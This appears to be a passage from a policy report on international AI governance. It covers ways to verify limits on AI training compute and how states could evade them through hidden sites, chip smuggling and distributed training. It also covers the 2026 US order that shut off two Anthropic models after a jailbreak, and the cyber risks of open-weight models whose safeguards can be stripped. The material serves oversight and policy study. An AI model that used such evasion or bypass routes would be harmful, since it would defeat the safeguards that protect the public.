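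Estimates of how long the rest would take depend on how hard governments try. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the University of Oxford, describes verifying rules on data-centre AI as possible within a few years, given serious effort. One scheme would require new monitoring devices in data centres and a separate data centre that all sides had verified. Scher and Thiergart believe that engineers could design and test one kind of tamper-resistant monitor in under two years and then attach it to existing chips, but they expect most other methods to take years. The American think tank IFP recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and that countries with national AI institutes develop the technical capacity together. These preparations don't commit anyone to a limit, so governments that disagree about the danger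 could still support them.

### A treaty to halt superintelligence

MIRI has also drafted the strictest detailed plan for using the chip supply chain to limit AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes banning new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requiring approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. People could keep using existing models, but the ban would cover new runs as large as the one behind DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Three other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten examined set their strict limits at 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ FLOP.

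Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. On the assumptions used above, 16 H100s would take five years to complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP but only 18 days to complete one of 10²² FLOP. A small group could therefore use unmonitored chips to carry out a run that required approval.

The treaty would also ban research into better training methods, because better algorithms let a developer build a more capable model with the same chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, and propose checking compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. They admit that banning research is normally a bad idea. The restrictions could last for decades, until scientists had shown that they could build superintelligence safely.

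Under the proposal, no one would build AI beyond the present frontier, and the United States and China would form the Executive Council that oversees the agreement. The council could admit other states with significant power or leverage over AI. Scher and colleagues want as many countries as possible to join the treaty, but only a few to have the power to change it, so that it can be adapted quickly. Countries that refused to join would face export controls and sanctions, and members might disrupt any project there that came close to superintelligence. The proposal does not list every means of disruption, but members could hardly rule out force if they believed the project would kill everyone.

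Critics could call this authoritarian, and Scher and colleagues concede that officials might abuse the power to monitor chips and track researchers. They reply that the present course is worse, since it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of superintelligence. An earlier MIRI report, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), makes that comparison less clear. It rated the danger of a harmful permanent order, such as a global dictatorship, as medium under both an international halt and light regulation like today's, and as high if the US government ran a national project to dominate AI. The halt did better than light regulation on loss of control, misuse and war. These ratings are Barnett and Scher's judgements, but they suggest that the case for a halt depends more on those other dangers than on tyranny.

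Barnett and Scher also distinguish a halt from an "Off Switch", their term for the technical, legal and institutional means to stop AI development if governments ever decide to. A government could want the switch without wanting to use it now. Building the switch is easier to defend than a halt, provided it doesn't belong to a single country.

### Counting the work

A shared inspectorate's workload depends on the number of sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 H100s. Visiting 1,000 such sites monthly would mean 12,000 visits a year. There were between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts, enough for 100 H100s, and visiting 20,000 of them monthly would mean 240,000 visits a year. Many of these buildings do no AI work, so the real task might be smaller, but someone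 would have to establish which ones to exclude.

Verification takes more visits when many countries don't trust each other's inspectors. If the 1,000 large sites are split between two countries and each inspects the other's once a month, they still make 12,000 visits a year. If the sites are split among ten countries and each insists on inspecting every foreign site itself, every site receives nine teams a month and the total rises to 108,000 visits a year.

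A country with no large data centre adds nothing to the number of inspections a shared inspectorate must carry out, so a hundred more members without frontier AI could join while adding little work. The inspection burden is a reason to limit the number of large sites, and perhaps the number of organisations that run them, but not to exclude countries from the agreement.

All these visits are to declared sites, so doubling them would not make inspectors more likely to find a hidden site with 10,000 chips. Such a site could finish the forbidden run in three days. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden compute would be the first part of verification to fail as the amount of compute needed for a violation shrinks. The next table combines their findings about what a searcher could see with the training times calculated above.

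| Size of site, in H100s | Time for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP | Power | What shows from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 days | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant, unusual for so small a building |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 290 days | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container |

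In one test, software searching satellite images for data centres found all those above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed the four smaller ones. The sample was small, and none of the owners had tried to hide their sites. Koopmanschap and Barten believe that even a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips could escape notice, although the larger ones would be difficult to hide.

Sales records help limit how many chips could be hidden. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of the others, leaving about a million. If those were as powerful as H100s, 1% of them in one place would be enough for the three-day run. Registering every new chip would make the search easier over time because the hidden stock could no longer grow, but each year of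 delay before registration begins adds more untracked chips.

### Four ways to lose the lever

More efficient training weakens verification most, because it affects every other part of the system. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. If that continued, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and the draft treaty would no longer require anyone to monitor its training. Governments could lower the thresholds, but they would then have to inspect thousands of smaller sites, and eventually people's home computers. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute required by a factor of about seven on its own. The treaty includes a ban on research, its most intrusive and least verifiable provision,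 because without one, limits on chips would work only for a time.

Any state can already afford to smuggle chips. A thousand H100s would cost about $31 million at the 2025 price and could complete the forbidden training run in a month. A smuggler could divert them in transit or buy them through a front company. Registration makes this harder because a missing chip leaves a gap in the records, but the records wouldn't show where the chip is.

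Developers could also spread a training run over several sites. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of about 5,000 chips, each of which might look too small to matter, training one large model together over long-distance connections. They would therefore rather track chips from the factory than search for suspicious buildings. Such training is less convenient because it needs fast connections, but a government breaking a treaty would accept some inconvenience to avoid detection.

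A domestic chip industry would remove the chokepoint. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could now build a secret factory for frontier chips, because it would be too large and complex. But a country willing to refuse inspectors openly wouldn't need to keep its factory secret. Sastry and colleagues warned in 2024 that controls on compute give excluded countries a reason to develop their own supply. Export controls can therefore strengthen the chokepoint for some years and weaken it afterwards. China is the most important case, since it has the money and motive to build its own industry and, according to the tally of chip owners, already has 1.12 million frontier chips. A lasting limit on training would need China's consent even if every foreign supplier cooperated with the United States.

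### Countries outside the agreement

Scher and Thiergart make the strongest argument for keeping compute in few countries. They point out that when export controls concentrate chips, fewer governments have to take part for verification to succeed. If three countries had all the large clusters, an agreement among them might be enough.

Supporters of inclusion can reply that a company or government trying to avoid inspection would go to a country outside the agreement, where it could rent a warehouse. Satellites can search that country without its permission, but they are reliable only for large sites. Finding smaller ones would require electricity records, building permits, flights over the area and local people willing to talk, and the host government controls access to most of these. As the size of a dangerous cluster shrinks, the agreement therefore depends more on countries that have no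 frontier AI of their own.

Scher and colleagues accept much of this. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries paused together without enforcement elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years. They propose attracting other states with benefits and pressuring those that hold out. The inclusion-first reply is that governments help more willingly when they helped write the rules. That seems likely for the dull, continuous work of checking power bills and customs forms, which sanctions can't easily compel. It is less convincing for a ruler who wants a secret AI project, because a seat on the council would not change his mind and could give him advance warning of inspections.

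### The supplier states

The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea each have at least one company essential to AI chip production, and Japan supplies specialised materials and equipment to chip factories. Although none of these countries leads in frontier models, each could disrupt the production of new AI chips by refusing exports, which gives it something close to a veto over the growth of compute.

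The veto affects only future chips. Millions of existing ones would keep running, so it could slow a race but not stop a dangerous training run next week. It also gives no right to inspect data centres. And a small country may find it hard to use its veto against a powerful ally. For example, ASML's machines contain American parts, which gives the United States a say in where they go, and Taiwan and South Korea depend on the United States for their security.

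The supplier states could use this commercial power to support oversight. They might sell chips only to buyers who register them and accept inspection, and in return ask for seats on the body that runs the inspections. Buyers would have little choice but to agree while they had no other source. The draft treaty allows these states to sit on its Executive Council but doesn't guarantee them seats, even though its controls on chip production would depend on their cooperation from the start.

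Taiwan is a problem for both designs. China claims the island as its territory and would resist sitting beside it on a council as an equal. Taiwan is also not a member of the UN, which inclusion-first governance relies on to represent everyone. An agreement that gave every UN member a vote could still leave out the government with authority over the world's most important chip factories.

### Who controls the lever

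The tools that let a government verify a limit on AI also let it deny AI to others. A registry shows where a rival's chips are. An export ban can enforce a safety rule or hold back a competitor. Governments can ban exports of models as well as chips, as the United States did with Anthropic's models in June 2026. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, makes the competitive purpose explicit, arguing that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power and that democracies have a narrow window in which to pull ahead.

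A remote off-switch would make coercion much faster, because a country whose chips stopped working could lose essential services the same day, even if it owned the chips. Half of the eight sets of proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include some kind of kill-switch. If one government held the only key, it could coerce every country that had bought the chips, and so could a faction that seized that government.

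Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. If the keys were held in Washington, Beijing, The Hague and Seoul, for instance, no single keyholder could shut down another country's hospitals. If three of the four approvals were enough, no single keyholder could protect a violator by refusing. Countries without a key would still have to trust the keyholders not to act together against them.

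The UN panel says countries increasingly need compute within their borders for autonomy and leverage, but a local data centre offers little protection against a supplier that can disable the chips inside it. Governments that expect suppliers to use this power against them therefore have good reason to refuse chips with remote controls, or to pay more for inferior ones without them. Each time a supplier uses the supply chain for commercial or political advantage, more buyers will look for a way around it, leaving fewer chips to count under a safety agreement.

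## The US order that shut off Anthropic's top models in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, an order from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to shut off its two most capable models for every customer in the world. Unlike a ban on chip exports, which weakens a country's AI slowly, a ban on access to a model can take effect in an evening, because most customers never hold the model themselves. They send requests over the internet to computers that the developer runs or rents, and the developer can stop answering.

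### Who got Mythos first

Two months before the order, Anthropic decided not to sell Claude Mythos Preview to the public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company feared attackers would use it. Instead, it started Project Glasswing, which gave the model to organisations that maintain important software so that they could repair the flaws before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names 11 partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions over 40 other organisations. Willison, who was not given access, wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* that the risks were credible and the delay in public access was a reasonable trade-off.

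Anthropic chose the recipients, but the US government had some influence over the choice. In late April the White House opposed a plan to add about 70 organisations, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. The National Security Agency was already using the model, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* (2026). On 2 June, after several weeks of work with partners and the government, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a successful attack on any partner's software could be catastrophic, and for most partners could affect over 100 million people.

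By then the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. When a company repairs a widely used operating system, it protects people in countries that have no Glasswing partner. But a ministry's own payroll software can be repaired this way only if the ministry, or someone working for it, has access to such a model. Modern Diplomacy's *Claude Mythos and the Global South’s AI Governance Dilemma* similarly argues that countries outside the partner group get less warning and less time to prepare, although their public institutions may be less able to withstand an attack.

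Anthropic accepted that hundreds of thousands of organisations would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, about a thousand times the number that had Mythos. It also expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. An organisation left out of Glasswing might therefore have only months to find help elsewhere.

### From release to shutdown

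On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards, including smaller AI systems that block dangerous cybersecurity requests. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing partners received it.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards). With it, they got Fable to identify a number of software flaws and show how an attacker could exploit one of them. The government learned of their report and asked Anthropic to act. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that officials asked the company to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

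Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. From then on, the company needed a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 anywhere in the world. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. That night, Amazon's cloud business confirmed that Anthropic had asked it to cut off "all users in all regions", according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. Anthropic's other models kept running.

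In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an administration official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks.

### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of emerging technologies that are essential to national security. He acted through an "is informed" letter, which the department can use to tell a single company privately that it needs a licence. The department had often sent such letters to stop sales of chip technology to China, but an export-control expert quoted in The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) said the department had never before used its power over emerging technologies.

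Lutnick's stated reason for the order, Reuters reported, was that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), lawyers at Mayer Brown think that fear has a factual basis, given what the models can reportedly do. But the regulation Lutnick cited concerns particular countries, and he applied it to all foreigners, including Canadians and Danes. Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for that.

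The harder legal question is whether giving foreigners access to Fable counts as an export. American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But a person who uses Fable sends a question and gets an answer, without ever seeing the model's parameters or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to describe this as releasing the technology. The Commerce Department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which suggests that the department did not already have that power.

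The government could reply that access may amount to a slow transfer of the technology, because a foreign developer can put a huge number of questions to a model and train its own model on the answers. The Harvard essay counters that engineers can also laboriously reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, yet the export rules don't treat giving a foreigner that version as a release. The government could also argue that some answers are themselves controlled technology, for example if they contain information needed to build tools for a cyberattack. Rozenshtein considers this arguable. It would justify blocking those answers, but to justify blocking all foreign use, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop them.

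No court has ruled on the order, so the power behind it will still be legally untested if another administration wants to use it. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* recounts.

### How dangerous was the bypass?

Anthropic obeyed the order but disputed the reasons for it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company complained that the letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It said the flaws in the demonstration it had reviewed were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. Recalling every model with a similar weakness, it argued, would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic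 wanted officials to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

Anthropic later gave the exploit demonstration from the Amazon report to eight other models, and all eight could reproduce it, including its own Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If these results are right, the order did not keep that particular ability from Chinese intelligence, which could have used Kimi K2.7.

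The results come from the company whose product was at stake, and they cover only one technique. An official could reasonably have worried more about the next technique. Anthropic itself had said that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually, which would unlock a broad range of dangerous abilities, and behind its safeguards, Fable had the abilities of Mythos. On this view, a small weakness was a reason to take the model down before anyone found a larger one. But Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber capabilities, which is hard to reconcile with a general policy of caution.

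Outsiders cannot settle the disagreement because the government has not published its evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing body, did that evaluation. Yet Anthropic reports that the center's researchers tested the original and improved safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

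Politics makes the motive for the June order harder to judge. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. This doesn't prove that Lutnick acted out of spite, since a government can dislike a company and still be right about its product, but nobody can check his motive without published criteria.

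The order also raises doubts about how well governments supervise frontier developers. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable and approved it before its release. If so, official testers either missed the weakness or considered it acceptable, and the government changed its mind only after another company reported the bypass within three days of the launch. This is a problem for the few-developers view, because the government had early access to one of only a handful of companies and still learned of the bypass from another company.

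### How access came back

Access returned in two stages, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and the letters from Lutnick show.

| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public, worldwide | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | US organisations on a government list, with their foreign employees |
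| 30 June | Controls lifted | Controls lifted |
| 1 July | The public, worldwide | Access restored, by Anthropic's account |

Commerce Secretary Lutnick attached a list of organisations approved for the first stage to his letter of 26 June and reserved the right to change it "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list included over 100 US companies and federal agencies. Lutnick was now choosing who could use Mythos, as Anthropic had done for the model's first users in April.

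Some foreign users of Mythos 5 did not regain access immediately when the controls were lifted on 30 June. Anthropic wrote that day that it was still coordinating with the government to extend access to its other partners at home and abroad. Access to both models "is now restored", according to a 1 July note, which does not mention those partners separately.

To get its models back online, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. It promised to give designated government partners early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, so that the partners can test both before release. It also promised to notify the government of serious jailbreaks, set aside computing power for government research and help write a voluntary industry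 standard.

All these promises are to the US government. Anthropic hopes they might become a template for global coordination, but they give no other government a right to test a model or hear about a jailbreak.

### Reactions abroad

The order treated allies and adversaries alike. Techzine reports that ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, was invited to join Project Glasswing and then learned that it could no longer have access. The British prime minister's office asked the White House for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). Britain lost access even though its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch.

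The European Commission objected to discrimination against European users (Bertuzzi, 2026), and then opened talks with Washington instead of with Anthropic. *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (Shamir, 2026) reports that politicians as far apart as Gabriel Attal, Jordan Bardella and Geert Wilders called for Europe to have its own AI. The specialists in The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* were less united. Some wanted massive joint investment, while others thought Europe could not compete and should secure its access through contracts and trade policy.

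The second group's plan is cheaper but has a serious problem. Anthropic's customers had contracts too, and those could not oblige the company to break American law. A trade agreement between governments would offer more protection, unless Washington invoked national security, as it did in June, to override it.

India had much to lose from the order because it accounts for 5.8% of Claude.ai use, second only to the United States. The Wire noted that the order came days after reports that India had gained access to Mythos Preview. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* describes the proposals that followed for a $5 billion fund for Indian AI and greater use of open models. Nandan Nilekani and N. Chandrasekaran, two of the country's best-known business figures, disagreed and favoured building applications over frontier models,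 according to Outlook Business' *US blocks foreign access to advanced AI models*. *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (Gupta, 2026) reports that India's IT ministry, meanwhile, began developing its own means of testing critical software instead of waiting for Mythos. This is less ambitious than building a frontier model, but it addresses the need that Glasswing was supposed to meet.

IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* warns against treating the order as the US switching off Europe's AI. Customers lost two models but kept the rest of the service, and the dependence the order exposed extends well beyond Europe. Fable had been public for only three days, so few hospitals or ministries could have come to rely on it. The shutdown inconvenienced most foreign customers and set back some cyberdefenders. We can infer little from it about what would happen to a country that suddenly lost a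 model after running its public services on it for five years.

### One firm, one government, no appeal

Critics of concentration see the case as evidence of how few people can decide who in the world may use the best AI. Anthropic's managers made that decision in April, and Lutnick made it in June. Kessler told Congress that the order needed no formal approval from the State, Defense or Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. No foreign government took part in the decision or had a formal way to challenge it.

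Americans had several ways to push back. Legion sued, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress sent Lutnick 12 questions, including what criteria he would use to restore access and who would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). This pressure may not be what ended the ban, but a foreign ministry could not have applied it.

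Foreign users benefited from that pressure by accident. Anthropic switched the models off for Americans too, but only because it could not tell which customers were foreign. If developers start to check passports, as the former White House official Dean Ball expected after the order, a later government could cut off only foreigners, and American companies would have much less reason to object. The list of 26 June was already a step in that direction, since it restored Mythos 5 to American organisations while others waited.

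The government's influence also extended beyond Anthropic. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners on the day Lutnick sent that list. The executive order of 2 June had made such cooperation voluntary. But when a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next company come forward, he replied that companies now knew about the "tools at our disposal". Other companies may therefore do as officials ask to avoid receiving such a letter.

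Such pressure weakens companies' ability to refuse the state, which is one protection against a seizure of power. Anthropic used that ability when it turned down the Pentagon's terms on surveillance and weapons, and the promises it published in June do not reverse that refusal. But a president who wanted an AI company's help with something unlawful could threaten to stop its sales at 90 minutes' notice, and a company about to go public would find that hard to resist. Having more developers in the United States would not remove the threat, since the same official could write to all of them, though developers in other countries would be out of his reach.

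### Withdrawn within hours

Supporters of having few developers can argue that the order worked because only one company held the model. The US government judged it dangerous, and by that night no customer anywhere could use it. This would have been impossible if thousands of people had held copies, as they do with open-weight models. Supporters can also argue that the lack of an appeal was an advantage, because consulting 193 governments would have left the model running for months.

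The government could shut the model off quickly because Anthropic had not given customers copies of it and was subject to US law. An official could have sent the same order to twenty American companies with closed models in an afternoon. Stopping a single Chinese company with the same model would have required Beijing's consent. The case therefore supports keeping dangerous models closed more strongly than it supports having five developers instead of fifteen.

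The shutdown was also incomplete. Lutnick's letter did not mention the earlier Mythos Preview, and some Glasswing members, including the industrial security company Dragos, continued to use it. Other companies' models also stayed available. If Anthropic's tests are accurate, the ability that alarmed officials was already widespread, and withdrawing two models did little to contain it. A shutdown works best when only one or two developers have an ability, and Anthropic itself estimated that this would be true of Mythos's abilities for a year at most.

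Nobody can say whether the order prevented an attack. Before 12 June, Anthropic had received no report of a Fable jailbreak that led to harm, and an attack that never happened leaves no evidence. The order also took Mythos 5 away from people who were using it for defence, and nobody has counted the flaws that went unrepaired in those weeks. The harm from the interruption was small if officials were right about the danger, but if Anthropic was right, the government interrupted useful work over a weakness that mattered little. The order tested whether a government can stop a cooperative company that disagrees with it. Anthropic complied the same night, but a developer that concealed a model or moved it abroad would be much harder to stop.

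The government could act quickly without letting one official decide how long the stop lasts. A law could let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model at once, with the suspension ending after, say, two weeks unless independent reviewers had seen the evidence and agreed. Days before the letter came, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for a similar power to block models based on outside assessments, with protection against political favouritism. Allies could supply some of the reviewers, and Britain's institute already knew Fable's safeguards well enough to give a second opinion within the 18 days that the controls lasted. But reviewers would need to see how the bypass worked, and a government that feared foreign intelligence services would want to share that with very few other countries, probably excluding any without a testing institute.

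## Open-weight models: what happens when capability spreads

Several companies publish open-weight models that are not far behind the frontier, and an order like the one that shut off Claude Fable 5 would not work on them. Open release is therefore the most direct existing test of what happens when capability spreads.

### What a download contains

A hospital that downloads a model can train it further for its own needs and run it on its own computers, so patients' records never leave the building. The developer can't later change or retire the hospital's copy, as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*. Open models can also help with languages that commercial developers neglect and in places without reliable internet, according to Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management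 Framework*. Someone in Eritrea, for example, could try to correct an open model's Tigrinya translations.

Tse and colleagues work for Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.ai, a Chinese company that publishes the GLM series of open-weight models. Z.ai has a commercial interest in open release, so the framework's frank discussion of the risks is more credible than its list of benefits.

Running a large model takes expensive machines. GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August 2026, has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At one byte each, they would fill the memory of four H100 chips, and serving users takes more memory. Eight H100s cost about $250,000 at the 2025 price, which a university or ministry can afford. People with less money have to wait for smaller models to catch up. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that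 models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within a year.

The same buyer could not come close to training such a model. Epoch AI estimates that training Z.ai's earlier GLM-4.7 took 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Eight H100s running at 40% of their peak speed would need about 44 years to do that much computation. The download also usually leaves out the training data and code, so the buyer can't reproduce the model. Developers don't have to release the weights of their next model either. Alibaba published the weights of a leading model in July 2025, but in 2026 it offered Qwen 3.6 Plus only through an online interface.

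### How far behind

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score for each model. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that since January the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. That is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI had put the lag at three months.

AISI's July 2026 estimate covers only cyberattacks. AISI tested two leading Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and estimated that they were four to seven months behind the best closed models. It had previously measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

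AISI gave the models 70 short tasks with five attempts at each. The easiest needed some technical background, and the hardest would normally require an expert with over ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and V4-Pro matched one released five months before. AISI also had them attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far on this task as a closed model nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and behind the frontier when it was released, so AISI's headline range understates how far V4-Pro lags.

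The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found the same four-month lag for GLM-5.2 on cyber, but judged its general abilities similar to GPT-5.2's, a model six months older. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3 lagged by six to seven months on cyber. These figures don't show a clear trend, because the gap AISI measured narrowed while Epoch AI's estimate of the general gap rose slightly.

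The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. AISI's figures probably overstate it slightly, since AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models. Four to eight months seems a fair estimate, with a wider margin of error for any particular skill.

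### What a few months are worth

A government that restricts only the strongest closed model therefore delays public access to that model's abilities by months. The delay can still be worthwhile. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026. Six months later, the best open model on Epoch AI's cyber index, GLM-5.3, matched the best closed models from early 2026, before Mythos. By that measure, the organisations with access to Mythos had at least half a year to repair their software before anyone could download an equally capable model.

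The lag also depends on a few companies continuing to publish their models. If they stopped, the public would wait much longer, although the companies and their governments would still have the models.

Z.ai took a small step in that direction with GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company delayed releasing the weights by two weeks because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, and gave selected security partners access first. A Concordia AI researcher quoted in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* believed this was the first time a Chinese developer had publicly cited safety as the reason for such a delay. In its model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai calls the cyber ability "emergent" and says it developed faster than expected. But Axios notes that Z.ai deliberately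 trained the model on cyber tasks, so only the speed of its progress can have been a surprise.

Partners had enough time to test the model in two weeks, but that was too short to repair the world's software. Z.ai's own ledger listed 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects. Published fixes can also help attackers. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that researchers had used GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working one-click attacks, after the fixes were public but before they reached users. They did this for six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

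### Safeguards and misuse

Developers of open-weight models give up several forms of control that developers of closed models keep, as AISI and Tse et al. describe.

| | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | The developer or its government can cut off access | Nobody can recall the copies |
| Misuse | The developer can monitor use, block requests and ban users | The developer can't see what users do with their copies |
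| Repairs | One repair protects every user | A repair protects only those who install it |
| Outside research | Researchers need the developer's permission to study the parameters | Anyone with the skill and machines can study them |

The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI judges that even closed developers' ability to prevent misuse is insufficient, and that developers of open models can do almost nothing to prevent it. After release, the main remaining safeguard is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, and AISI warns that people who have the weights can often undo this training easily.

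Recent tests support the panel's judgement. Safeguards hardly hindered AISI's work with GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro. In July 2026 British and American officials tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before its weights were due for release, and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). On the simulated company network it reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models, and it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. In another test, on 41 flaws in Chrome's code, Kimi K3 never managed to run arbitrary code, while the leading models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

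The testers had switched off some safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability, but the public versions have them on. No one was defending the simulated network, so Kimi K3's success shows a danger to small, poorly protected organisations more than to a bank.

The most durable protection may be to leave hazardous material out of the training data, because nobody can reactivate knowledge that a model never acquired. Tse and colleagues don't regard this approach as a complete defence, but they cite studies in which models trained this way resisted tampering far better and did no worse on unrelated tasks. The approach probably suits biology better than cybersecurity, since finding flaws in software is close to ordinary programming. Few developers check how dangerous their models could become after malicious modification, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global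 AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

Evidence about real attacks is much thinner. The UN panel reports documented cases of criminals using AI to help with cyberattacks, but there seems to be no reliable count of those that involved open models. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) describes a "striking dearth of knowledge" about how attackers actually use AI, and notes that the main incident database relies on what journalists choose to report. A count could also understate misuse of open models, because closed developers can detect misuse and publish it, while a criminal with a downloaded model leaves no record with its developer. No known attack with an open model has come near the scale of a catastrophe. This is mildly reassuring about the models of the past few years, but much less so about stronger ones.

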